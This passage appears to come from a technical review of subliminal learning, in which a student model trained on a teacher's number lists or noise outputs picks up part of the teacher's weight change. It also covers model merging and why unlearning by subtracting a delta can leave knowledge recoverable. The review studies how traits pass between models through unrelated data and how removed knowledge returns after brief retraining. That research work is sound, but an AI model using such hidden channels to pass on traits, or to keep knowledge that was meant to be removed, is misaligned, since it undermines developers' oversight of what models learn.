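Keeping the deltas separate avoids this problem. On a PhoneBook of 64,000 tokens, a single rank-32 adapter did not store all the entries well. Eight rank-4 adapters, with the same total number of trained weights, did well when each stored an eighth of the entries and the researchers turned on the right one for each question. The deltas could therefore hold the facts, and combining the deltas seems to cause the loss.

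Some facts survive merging much better than others. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 questions about named people and things, each with eight possible answers. The model got 1,107 right. For each of the other 824, the researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text about the subject, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer. They then repeatedly merged each adapter with 50 others chosen at random and counted how often the merged model still answered correctly.

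Some corrections survived every merge and others survived none, which is far more variation than if every correction had the same chance of surviving. The best predictor of survival was how close the base model's probability for the right answer had been to its probability for its top choice. Corrections usually survived better when that gap was small. The size of the weight change was almost unrelated to survival, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Adapters that always survived remained reliable when merged with either fragile or robust adapters.

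This is good evidence that corrections differ in how well they merge, but it may overstate how much each adapter contributes. When the base model is already close to the right answer, small changes from the other 50 adapters could be enough to make it answer correctly. Comparing each merge with the same merge minus one adapter would separate that adapter's effect from the others'. An adapter could also lead the model to pick the right option from eight by making, say, any French city more likely, without storing the particular city.

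Rahamim and colleagues found the same pattern for whole tasks. They merged adapters from a set of 81 for Mistral-7B, each with at least 99% accuracy on its own task, and merging did less damage where the base had already performed well. How well a change survives merging therefore seems to depend on how far fine-tuning had to move the base, rather than on whether the change encodes a fact or a skill. An entirely new fact is often far from anything the base would otherwise answer.

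*MergeBench* (2025) reports that merged models retain more of the base model's knowledge than models trained on all the tasks together. But the base had that knowledge before any fine-tuning, and merging probably protects it by keeping the weights near the base. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the fragility of facts that came from the deltas.

### Does subtracting a delta remove facts?

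If a delta holds facts, subtracting it ought to remove them. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers fine-tune the model on the material they want it to forget until it overfits, then subtract the resulting delta from the original model. With LoRA, negating B has the same effect because it negates BA. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) notes that the method can become unstable when developers use it to remove several sets of material one after another.

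The model usually first learned the material during pre-training, and this delta records only what changes when the model trains on the same material again. So even if subtracting the delta stops the model from giving an answer, the information could still be in the weights.

Experiments with other unlearning methods show that this is a serious possibility. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent on the model Yi-6B, training it to make the unwanted answers less likely. Retraining then brought accuracy back to 78.2%, compared with 78.9% before the unlearning. Accuracy stayed close to zero under prompting tricks and under quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits and might have been expected to wipe out a small change.

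Retraining could teach the model the answers again, so the data used for it matters. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) retrained models on part of the forgotten material that did not contain the keywords it was testing for. When the unlearning had been shallow, the keywords came back in more than 70% of cases. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods that remove knowledge by disturbing a model's activations. Retraining on a few examples from the forgotten subject or a related one restored the knowledge completely, while unrelated examples did not. Retraining on biology even restored some forgotten knowledge about cybersecurity, which it seems unlikely to have taught the model from scratch.

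Neither gradient ascent nor disturbing the activations involves subtracting a delta, so these results apply to subtraction only by analogy. There is one case where the outcome is certain. Subtracting the exact delta that taught a fact restores the base, which never had it. Subtracting a fraction c of that delta gives

θ₀ + δ − cδ = θ₀ + (1 − c)δ

and the remainder might make the fact easy to relearn.

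The same reasoning applies to a student that acquires a partial copy. It might fail to produce Ilse Tarnow's birthplace but still encode some trace of it. A researcher could test for this by teaching the fact to the student and a control, then checking whether the student needs fewer examples. The researcher would also have to teach both models new facts the teacher never learned, in case the student had become faster at learning facts in general.

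### What would a partial copy keep?

A simple calculation suggests why a weak copy might pass on a preference and not a new fact. Let g be the gap between the base model's logit for its top answer and its logit for the right one, and let s be how far the full delta shifts that gap in favour of the right answer. If the effect is proportional to the size of the delta, a student with a fraction c of it will prefer the right answer over the old one when

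c·s > g

Suppose the shift is proportional to the fraction of the delta copied, and the full delta gives a shift of 6. A fact with a gap of 1 then requires copying about 17% of the delta, while a fact with a gap of 5 requires about 83%. Proportionality is only an approximation, but the calculation is consistent with the finding that merged models keep the facts their base nearly knew.

A preference can show up without crossing any such threshold, because the number-sequence experiment measures how often students name the teacher's animal. Raising the logit for "owl" by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so a student that had named owls 1% of the time would name them nearly 2.7% of the time. That increase is easy to detect over thousands of answers, even if "owl" never becomes the student's most common answer.

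Part of this difference comes from how researchers measure facts and preferences. PhoneBook counts a number as correct only if every character matches. A model that got each of ten digits right 90% of the time, independently, would reproduce the whole number only about 35% of the time. A fair comparison would also measure changes in the log-probability of the right answer, which would show partial gains that exact recall misses.

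Noise probably hurts specific facts more as well. Suppose an output depends on Σ dᵢxᵢ, where dᵢ are the entries of a delta and xᵢ the activations they multiply. If DARE drops each entry with probability p, it adds a variance of

p/(1 − p) × Σ dᵢ²xᵢ²

With p = 0.9, the multiplier is 9. Different questions produce different activations, so some of these errors should cancel out when a researcher averages over 50 questions about animals, but recalling a single phone number involves no such averaging. Random errors in a student's copy should have a similar effect.

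Comparisons of compressed deltas give weaker support for the idea that compression harms facts more than skills. DARE did worse than averaging on the PaperQA adapters, but its results for skills range from about as good as TIES to disastrous, so they provide no stable baseline. Training at low rank doesn't answer the question either. Feng and colleagues' rank-1 student acquired its teacher's preference, but rank-1 adapters can also store a great many random bits, so low rank alone doesn't favour preferences over facts. Training at rank 1 also differs from cutting a finished delta down to rank 1, because training can fit the facts into the available space, whereas cutting discards whatever lies in the other directions.

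None of these experiments reduces the rank or precision of a finished delta that holds both new facts and a new preference, then compares how quickly each is lost. The prediction that a lossy copy would favour dispositions is plausible, but it rests on simple calculations and results from model merging. The copy may also miss the facts for a different reason. Tang and Yang (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* that weight changes for facts and for skills point in almost unrelated directions, so a student could copy much of one while acquiring very little of the other.

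## Why would training on unrelated outputs copy part of a teacher's weight change?

A student that trains on number lists has no access to its teacher's weights, so it can copy parts of the teacher's delta only through the delta's effect on those numbers. A short version of Cloud and colleagues' alignment proof shows why this effect is enough to push the student in roughly the right direction, and extending the proof slightly shows which parts of a delta a student could recover.

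### The first training step

The student starts at the base weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights are θ₀ + D, where D is the teacher's delta. Let f(θ) be the list of all outputs that a model with weights θ gives on the unrelated inputs. The Jacobian J is a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight increases from its value in the base.

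If D is small, the linear approximation behind the tangent-space model applies, and the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JD. In the same way, a student with delta δ has outputs that differ from the base model's by about Jδ. The squared error between student and teacher is then

L(δ) = ½|Jδ − JD|²

Training starts at δ = 0, where the gradient of L is −JᵀJD. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with learning rate η the first step is

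δ₁ = ηJᵀJD

Here JD is the error in the outputs, and multiplying by Jᵀ turns it into a change to the weights. The inner product with D shows whether this change points the same way as the teacher's delta:

D·δ₁ = ηDᵀJᵀJD = η|JD|²

A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if JD = 0, meaning the teacher's delta had no first-order effect on any of the outputs. The calculation holds whether or not the inputs are related to what the teacher learned.

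The argument requires a shared base. If the student started from other weights, with Jacobian J′, its first step would be J′ᵀ multiplied by an error that also included the difference between the two bases' outputs. The step's inner product with D would no longer be a square, so it could have either sign.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, give this derivation for squared error. They also restate Cloud and colleagues' theorem, in which a single step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's own gradient step. A positive inner product doesn't always bring the student closer to the teacher, because a long step can overshoot. The squared distance to the teacher changes by

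|δ − D|² − |D|² = |δ|² − 2D·δ

so the student gets closer only if the step is short enough.

### Training to convergence

If the linear approximation keeps holding, repeating the step k times gives

δ_k = [I − (I − ηJᵀJ)ᵏ]D

This is easier to read one direction at a time. The matrix JᵀJ splits the space of weights into perpendicular directions, and the outputs have some overall sensitivity s to each of them. After k steps with a suitably small learning rate, the student has recovered a fraction

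1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵏ

of D's component in that direction. The fraction approaches 1 for any direction that affects the outputs at all, and stays at 0 where s = 0. The student's delta therefore converges to the projection of D onto the directions that the unrelated outputs can detect. Of all the weight changes that would reproduce the teacher's outputs, it is the smallest.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) derives nearly the same formula, plus a small penalty that damps directions with little effect on the outputs. The paper is mainly about quantum models but also covers ordinary networks. The formula makes the copy account more precise by identifying the "partial copy" as the part of the delta that shows up in the outputs.

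### A trait and a fact

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changes them by D = (0.6, 0.8). The first weight controls a trait, such as a love of owls, and the second controls a fact, such as Ilse Tarnow's birthplace. There is one unrelated output, and its sensitivities are J = (1, 0.1), so it responds ten times as strongly to the trait weight as to the fact weight. The teacher's delta changes this output by

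JD = 1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.68

The student trains until its own output has changed by 0.68. It can only move along (1, 0.1), so it ends at

δ = (0.68/1.01) × (1, 0.1) ≈ (0.67, 0.07)

The student has acquired slightly more of the trait than the teacher has, because training produces almost all of the change in output by adjusting the weight that affects it most. But it has acquired only about 8% of the fact.

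Under an exact projection, what the student misses is at right angles to what it learns, so D·δ = |δ|². The parameter cosine is then simply the ratio of the two lengths:

cos(δ, D) = |δ|/|D| ≈ 0.68

This student has less than 10% of the fact, even though its cosine of 0.68 would look like very strong evidence of copying in a real model.

The example also exposes a trap in the formula for the copy account, which writes the student's delta as c·D plus a remainder. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, split a student's delta in this way, with the remainder at right angles to D. They point out that the part along D pushes the student's outputs towards the teacher's in every context, including ones unrelated to the trait. That is correct, but the remainder affects those outputs too. Here the split is

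(0.67, 0.07) ≈ 0.46 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.40, −0.30)

The first term holds 46% of everything the teacher learned, including the fact, but the remainder removes most of the fact. So a clearly positive c doesn't mean that a student has acquired a fraction c of each thing the teacher learned.

A second unrelated output, with sensitivities (1, 0.2), could reveal the fact. Together, the two outputs are enough to determine both weights, so the student eventually recovers all of D, but much faster in some directions than in others. If the learning rate is set to recover the easiest direction in one step, the student is at about (0.70, 0.11) after that step. It then takes around 290 steps to cover half the remaining distance, reaching (0.65, 0.45). The student can therefore still be missing most of the fact when training ends, even though enough training on these outputs would recover it.

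### Why sampled tokens also work

The derivation used exact outputs, but in the usual experiment the student trains only on the tokens that the teacher wrote. Let p be the teacher's probabilities for the next token and q the student's. Training on a sampled token y minimises −log q(y), and the gradient of this loss with respect to the student's logits is q − e_y, where e_y is 1 for token y and 0 for every other token. Averaged over tokens drawn from p, the gradient becomes

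q − p

This is also the gradient of the forward KL divergence that logit distillation minimises. At any position in the teacher's text, training on sampled tokens therefore gives the same gradient on average as training on the full probabilities, as long as the teacher samples from its full distribution. The theorem also carries over. For small D, the expected inner product of the first step with D is η times the variance of the logit changes JD at each position, taken under the base model's probabilities and summed over positions, so it can't be negative.

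The noise, however, can be far larger than the signal. Suppose the base gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.50 each, and the teacher's delta raises 7 to 0.52. Matching the probabilities pushes the student's logit for 7 up by 0.02 times the learning rate. A sampled 7 pushes it up by 0.50 and a sampled 8 pushes it down by 0.50. The average is

0.52 × 0.50 − 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.02

as before, but the noise in one sample is about 25 times the signal. It would take around 625 independent samples to bring the noise in the average down to the size of the signal.

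This may partly explain why new examples help more than repeated ones. Feng and colleagues found that repeating a small set of number lists did not have the same effect as adding lists. New lists average out the random choices that repetition reuses, and can also reveal more directions of the delta.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, prove a related result for teachers that get their trait from a prompt. They score each response by how much more likely the teacher is to produce it under the biased prompt than under neutral ones. For responses written under the biased prompt, the expected score is an average of KL divergences, so it is never negative, though individual scores can be.

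They then tested whether the score predicts how training moves a student along a direction associated with the trait. The correlation was 0.05 to 0.27 for single responses and single training steps, and 0.77 to 0.85 for groups of responses and 200 training steps. This fits the idea that a weak signal builds up, but the comparison exaggerates the build-up because the second correlation comes from ten students, each trained on a group of responses with similar scores. Averaging over groups raises correlations even without more training.

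### The digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated subliminal learning in a small network that classifies MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned from labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on digits or labels. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) restates their result that a student trained on three auxiliary outputs classified more than 50% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

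This is possible because all the outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which changes its auxiliary outputs even though their own weights stay fixed. To match those outputs, the student has to change its hidden layers too. The teacher also changes the weights that lead from the hidden layers to the digit outputs, but these don't affect the auxiliary outputs, so this part of D is undetectable and the student copies none of it.

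Zhang and Chen calculated how much of D is detectable from the auxiliary outputs in a network of this kind, with 102,544 weights and six such outputs. On 102,400 noise images, the detectable part of D was 97% as long as D. Since the cosine equals this ratio, a student that followed the linear theory exactly would have a parameter cosine of about 0.97.

They also tried a much narrower channel between teacher and student. They trained a network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned a teacher from it to confuse trousers with sandals while still classifying digits correctly. The student started from the network before this fine-tuning and was trained to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a very small network with four hidden units, the detectable part of the teacher's delta was 56% as long as the whole delta, and the trained student confused trousers and sandals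 about 41% as often as the teacher did. In small convolutional networks, the student picked up almost none of the confusion.

More data might not have fixed this, since the four-unit network has only 3,240 weights and the student already matched 50,000 output values. Part of the reason is probably that the clothing outputs have their own weights, which can't be inferred from the digit outputs.

### Shared weights, outputs and inputs

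*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how matching the auxiliary outputs, which it calls "ghost outputs", changes the student's answers on digits. Both kinds of output are linear functions of the last hidden layer, with weight matrices W_z for the digits and W_h for the auxiliary outputs. The analysis uses a kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a weight change that alters the hidden layer's response to image x′ also alters its response to image x.

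In the simplest case, the teacher takes one training step on a digit x and the student takes one on a noise image x′. If g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit outputs, the student's digit outputs change by approximately

Δz ≈ −ηη_T MMᵀg, with M = W_z K(x, x′)W_hᵀ

where η_T is the teacher's learning rate. The direction −g is the one that reduces the teacher's loss, and

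(−g)·Δz = ηη_T|Mᵀg|²

This is again a square, so the student's answers on the digit cannot get worse to first order. The second matrix is the transpose of the first only because the teacher and student share their starting weights. The formula also implies that using very few auxiliary outputs should limit what passes to the student, because the rank of M is at most the number of those outputs. If the noise image affects the hidden layer through entirely different weights than the digit does, K is zero and nothing passes.

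Li and colleagues tested the first prediction on a network with one hidden layer and 20 auxiliary outputs, whose teacher reached 96.4% accuracy.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layer | 73.11% |
| Same start, training only the auxiliary output weights | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
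| No training | 8.37% |

Almost all the transfer thus comes through the hidden layer. Transfer fails when the student shares none of its teacher's starting weights, but Brockers and colleagues got some transfer with randomised hidden layers when the output weights still matched the teacher's.

Accuracy rose steeply as the number of auxiliary outputs went from one to ten, then levelled off at not much above 83%. Random noise worked better as input than real digit images. Li and colleagues explain that noise activates more of the hidden layer, while real images resemble one another and leave many directions untested. Shuffling the digits' pixels made transfer even weaker than with the original images. A single constant image also worked poorly, as the theory would suggest.

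They extended the test of inputs to Qwen2.5-7B, with a teacher prompted to love cats. The student named cats in 90.8% of its answers after training on number lists, in 63.1% after training on replies to random words, and in 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions. The untrained model did so in 3.2%. This agrees with the prediction that varied inputs transfer more, but the medical questions came from a list of only 30, so the weaker transfer from them could reflect the small number of prompts rather than their medical content.

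Li and colleagues go further and argue that a language model's vocabulary is so large that it passes on the whole signal without loss, which seems too strong. Having more tokens than hidden units can ensure that every change in the final layer alters the probabilities at least slightly, but some changes may barely alter them. As in the example with two outputs, such changes could take a very long time to learn, and sampling noise makes learning them harder.

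### Weak alignment over many steps

The theorem covers one step from the shared base, but a student takes hundreds or thousands. After the first step, the student is no longer at θ₀ and its Jacobian has changed. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked whether the alignment lasts. They repeated the digit experiment 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. At each step, they compared the gradient from matching the auxiliary outputs with the gradient that would have improved digit classification.

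The students reached an average accuracy of 55.28%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. The two gradients had a positive inner product on 78% of steps. Their alignment was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but still larger than chance would suggest. In a network with about 270,000 weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative.

Such small cosines can add up. If every step had a cosine of 0.0075 with one fixed direction and was otherwise random, the total change after 295 steps, roughly the number in this experiment, would have a cosine of about 0.13 with that direction, because the common part accumulates while the random parts mostly cancel. This is only an illustration, since the direction that improves classification isn't fixed, but it shows why a gradient cosine of 0.0075 should not be read as a parameter cosine, which compares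 the two finished deltas.

To test whether the alignment causes the transfer, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that would have improved digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the small aligned part matters. But they changed only the steps with a positive inner product and left alone the ones that made classification worse, so the intervention favored losing the skill as well as blocking it. Removing the aligned part from every step, whether it helped or hurt classification, would have been a fairer test.

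Weakening the alignment had a much smaller effect. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the student's auxiliary outputs near their original values early in training, final accuracy was still 48.97%.

Li and colleagues propose a reason why weak alignment persists. When the teacher takes many steps, the effect on a digit splits into one part that keeps the squared form, one from changes in the Jacobian, and one from the teacher's training on other images. They argue that the first part keeps accumulating while the last two act like noise and average out. Their measurements over 1,500 steps are consistent with this, but they assume, rather than prove, that the last two average to zero.

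### What the theorem does not guarantee

Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes that the teacher takes a single small step, so its delta D points in the direction that reduces its training loss fastest. A student that moves along D therefore reduces that loss too. A real teacher takes many steps, and its final delta may not point in the direction of steepest descent at θ₀. If D is small, the student's step still has a non-negative inner product with it, but this no longer guarantees that the student gets better at what the teacher learned.

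The student is also not guaranteed to move toward any particular thing the delta encodes. Suppose D is still (0.6, 0.8), but the unrelated output has sensitivities (1, −0.5). The teacher's delta changes this output by 0.2, and the student's first step is proportional to (0.2, −0.1). The step's inner product with D is positive, as it must be, but the student has moved away from the fact. With sensitivities of (−0.5, 1), it would move away from the trait. A similar effect could explain why some of van der Weijden and colleagues' students moved away from their teachers' favourite animals, although those teachers got their preferences from a prompt rather than a delta.

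More data doesn't always strengthen the transfer either. Hatami and colleagues note that each new group of examples does so only if the resulting updates are still aligned with D on average. They fine-tuned vision-language models to prefer certain animals or facial features, then trained students on the numbers these teachers wrote when counting shapes. The transfer raised how often students chose the preferred animal by up to about 10 percentage points, and more examples could strengthen it. The students' explanations also shared more wording with the biased teacher's than the control students' did, even when all of them chose the same image. The students had evidently picked up more than the measured preference, though this doesn't show how much of the teacher's weight change they copied.

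The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, so its guarantee doesn't cover Adam. Most of these experiments use Adam or a close relative, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Adam's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, up or down. In the example with sensitivities (1, −0.5), that step would be proportional to (1, −1), and its inner product with D is −0.2, so the student would move away from the teacher. The rescaling doesn't seem to prevent transfer in practice, and Tang and colleagues found that transfer also occurs without adaptive optimisers.

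With LoRA, the result holds in expectation but could fail for a particular initialization. A student's adapter usually starts with B at zero and a random A, and its first step can only change the weights along directions that A allows. For some choices of A, that step's inner product with D could be negative. Averaged over random choices of A, though, the step is proportional to the one that full fine-tuning would take.

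The linear approximation is harder to defend for real language models. In the linear theory, penalizing the size of the student's delta shrinks the recovered part of D in every direction, though it might raise one trait slightly, as stopping early does in the example with two outputs. But Feng and colleagues found that students at LoRA rank 256, trained on 10,000 number lists, barely acquired the teacher's preference, while adding a suitable penalty made them acquire it about as strongly as students at rank 8, or more so. The teachers were prompted, so they had no weight change D to project, but a purely linear account would still have trouble explaining such a large increase.

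Zhang and Chen found a similar limit when they varied how far the teacher moved from its starting weights. As the teacher moved further, the student's accuracy rose at first, because the signal in the auxiliary outputs became stronger. Beyond a certain distance, accuracy fell, even though the student and teacher still shared the same starting weights. Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the Jacobian changing as the teacher moves, so that matching the outputs no longer produces the same weight change in the student.

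## Does the student end up near the teacher in weight space?

If subliminal learning copies part of a teacher's delta, the student's delta should point partly in the same direction. In ordinary distillation, which provides some of the clearest measurements, students came to behave much like their teachers even though their deltas were nearly at right angles to the teachers' deltas. Other experiments have passed traits between models that never shared a base. So copying the teacher's delta is probably not the only way to transfer a trait, although a shared base often helps a great deal.

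### Similar behaviour, different weight changes

In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the deltas of students and teachers after on-policy distillation. Each teacher was the student's starting model after further training, usually reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding. The students had between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They trained mostly on mathematics and coding problems, and the teacher scored only the tokens the students chose.

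Across 43 checkpoints from seven families of teachers, the median parameter cosine was 0.069 (an angle of about 86 degrees) and the median functional cosine was 0.859 (about 31 degrees). Some checkpoints are intermediate stages of the same training run, so there are fewer than 43 independent results, but the gap between the two cosines is very large.

To measure the functional cosine, the researchers ran every model on the same fixed texts, which the student had written before any distillation. At each position, they took the 128 tokens to which the starting model gave the highest probability. If p₀(i) is the starting model's probability for token i, and p_a(i) is the probability under the teacher or the trained student, the recorded change is

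v_a(i) = √p₀(i) × [log p_a(i) − log p₀(i) − average change at that position]

The functional cosine compares the teacher's and the student's values across all positions. The factor √p₀(i) gives the most weight to tokens that were already likely. The measure therefore captures changes in general behaviour well, but a new fact about something the texts never mention would barely affect it.

The parameter cosine of 0.069 is small but far above chance. Two random directions among 4 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00002 in magnitude, which is thousands of times smaller. However, the square of the cosine gives the share of the student delta's squared length that lies along the teacher's delta, and that is only about 0.5%. For the functional changes, the same calculation gives about 74%.

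Random directions are also a rather weak baseline. Any two rounds of fine-tuning might change some of the same weights just because those weights are easy to change. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between a teacher's delta and that of a student with the same base but a different teacher. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of the 0.069 is related to what the teacher learned.

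Students of the same teacher can end up with very different deltas. Wang and colleagues trained one coding student on a single prompt, a simple exercise about adding or subtracting two numbers, and its average coding score fell from 53.3% to 50.0%. Another student with the same teacher and starting weights trained on 48 prompts and reached 61.8%. The two deltas had a parameter cosine of 0.123 and a functional cosine of 0.474.

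The researchers then continued training the weaker student on an effective set of 48 prompts. Its score rose to 63.2%, and its functional cosine with the other student rose to 0.957, but their parameter cosine rose only to 0.156. By distance, the student moved much closer to the other student in behaviour but slightly further away in weights. Many weight changes can evidently produce nearly the same behaviour, at least on the texts used for the comparison.

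### Could the student's delta still be a projection?

A low parameter cosine doesn't by itself rule out copying. In the linear theory, the student's delta is a projection of the teacher's, and the cosine equals the length of the student's delta divided by the length of the teacher's. A cosine of 0.069 would fit this theory if the student's delta were 6.9% as long as the teacher's.

Suppose an output is the sum of 210 weights, and training the teacher raised one of them by 1. Gradient descent to match the teacher's output would raise each of the student's weights by 1/210. The student would match the output exactly, but its delta would be 1/√210 ≈ 0.069 times as long as the teacher's, and the cosine between the two deltas would also be 0.069.

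Comparing the lengths of the weight changes would test this explanation. Wang and colleagues report lengths only for the functional changes, but their training settings allow a rough estimate. Adam, which they used for the students, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate at each step. In the mathematics pair, the teacher took 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the student took 15 steps at 10⁻⁵. If both moved steadily in one direction, the student's delta would be about 0.3 times as long as the teacher's:

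(15 × 10⁻⁵) / (500 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.3

If both models' weights moved at random, the length of each delta would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the student's delta would be about 1.7 times as long as the teacher's. The same calculation for the coding pair, with 300 steps for the teacher and 100 for the student, gives a ratio between 3.3 and 5.8. An exact projection cannot be longer than the original vector.

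This estimate assumes that the teachers also trained with Adam and that teacher and student moved about equally steadily, so it can't settle the question. Still, it suggests that the students' deltas were probably of ordinary length and mostly pointed in directions other than the teacher's, rather than being short, faithful copies of part of the teacher's delta. Adam's rescaling of each weight's step could cause some of this, as could noise from scoring only the token the student chose.

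The lengths also determine c, the fraction in the copy account's formula:

c = parameter cosine × |δ_student| / |δ_teacher|

c would be about 0.07 if the two deltas were equally long, and about 0.21 if the student's were three times as long. If outputs responded roughly linearly to weight changes, the part of the student's delta along the teacher's would produce only 7% to 21% of the teacher's change in outputs, and most of the similarity in behaviour would have to come from the rest of the student's delta.

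A high functional cosine also doesn't show that the student ended up close to the teacher, because it measures only the direction of change. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight student with a 30-billion-weight teacher that had a different base. After training on easy arithmetic problems, the student's functional cosine with the teacher was 0.318 on mathematical text, but the KL divergence between their predictions had grown by 13.6%. The student had changed partly in the teacher's direction, but its other changes moved its predictions further from the teacher's overall.

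None of these experiments tested subliminal learning, because the prompts mostly concerned the skills the teachers had learned. The closest case is a student trained on 48 coding prompts with the mathematics teacher. Its average score on mathematics competitions rose from 15.5% to 30.9%, compared with 46.5% for a student trained on 48 mathematics prompts. But the students might mostly have learned to reason at greater length. The one trained on mathematics prompts wrote about six times as much on science questions as it had before training.

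Training on number lists could give a parameter cosine higher or lower than 0.069. But the result does show that when two models share a base, one can learn to behave like the other without their deltas becoming similar.

### Matching outputs without matching hidden layers

In the digit experiment, researchers can vary which starting weights the student shares with its teacher. Brockers and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The last hidden layer fed two sets of output weights, an auxiliary head for the meaningless outputs and a class head for the ten digits. They gave parts of the student new random weights, then trained it on the teacher's auxiliary outputs for noise images.

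| Part of the student with new random weights | Digit classification after training on noise |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's accuracy with enough auxiliary outputs |
| First, second or both hidden layers | Weaker, but returns with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Severely reduced |
| Class head | At chance, however many auxiliary outputs there are |

With new hidden layers, the student has no reason to reproduce the teacher's delta weight by weight, because, as in the unit-swapping example, the same weight may now have a different function. The transfer must therefore depend on something else. Let z_T(x) and z_S(x) be the activations of the teacher's and student's last hidden layers on image x, and let Ω_A be their shared auxiliary head. A student that matches the auxiliary outputs satisfies

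Ω_A z_S(x) = Ω_A z_T(x)

With at least 256 suitably different auxiliary outputs, the student can match the teacher's outputs on an image x only if z_S(x) = z_T(x). The student then has the same last-layer activations as the teacher, even if its earlier weights produce them differently. With fewer outputs, the activations can still differ on each image, but matching the outputs on many images can reduce this freedom. If the activations also match on real digits, the class head can turn the student's activations into the right answers.

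This explains why the class head matters so much. The student's training never uses or changes its class head, so randomising that head doesn't affect what the hidden layers learn. The hidden layers may still distinguish the digits, with the student failing only because the random head can't turn their activations into correct answers. Testing the student's answers would miss this, but training a new class head on a few labelled digits might reveal it.

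Sharing the two heads was enough for some transfer even when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher. It was also enough for a convolutional network, which processes images with small repeated filters. The researchers used smoother noise patterns for this network because independent pixel noise hardly activated its filters. Students with very narrow layers could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, while very wide ones tended to fit the noise images without learning anything that carried over to new images.

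Sharing all the starting weights did not guarantee transfer. As Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer to as many as 10,000 units, the student's accuracy first improved and then collapsed, while the teacher's stayed high. In wide networks, training changed the student's auxiliary head and the teacher's class head so much that the two models' heads no longer matched well. Freezing the auxiliary head slowed the collapse considerably.

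Brockers and colleagues conclude that compatible heads, rather than shared starting weights, determine whether subliminal learning works. This seems right for their networks, but in the successful cases with new hidden layers, both heads still started with the teacher's weights. Two independently trained networks would not normally share head weights.

Language models also use the same output matrix for every token. The researchers suggest that its rows for numbers might act as the auxiliary head and its rows for animals as the class head. They cite evidence that models from the same family often arrange tokens in similar relative positions, which could make their outputs partly compatible. They did not test this in language models.

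### Transfer between separately trained language models

Tang and colleagues tested how much shared history language models need for subliminal learning. They used small models without chat training, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with about 1 billion. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists generated by that teacher. A student's gain is its probability of naming the animal minus that of a matching control student.

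Their phrase "same initialization" means that two models began pre-training with the same random weights. Such models have different weights by the end of pre-training, so only the "same model" pairs share a base in the sense used here.

The researchers counted a student as successful if it was more likely to name the animal than any of the control students were for the same pair of models. The gains in the table are in percentage points and cover only successful students.

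| Relation between teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
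| OLMo: same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: different initialization and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Between Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

A shared base is not strictly necessary for subliminal learning, since some transfer occurred in every condition, including between models with different architectures. In Pythia, 5,010 students succeeded when both initialization and data order differed. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels of treated and control students, at most 586 did in 95% of trials.

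The gains were small. The median gain of 0.8 points covers only the 19% of students that beat every control, so a typical student gained even less. Tang and colleagues also note that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. The same protocol barely harmed OLMo.

Starting pre-training from the same random weights helped transfer in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo. The weights at the end of pre-training seem to matter more. The researchers retrained Pythia-160M with its original initialization, data order and version of the training code, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. Transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as transfer between models trained on the data in different orders. Small numerical differences can apparently grow during training until the models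 lose much of the benefit of starting from the same weights.

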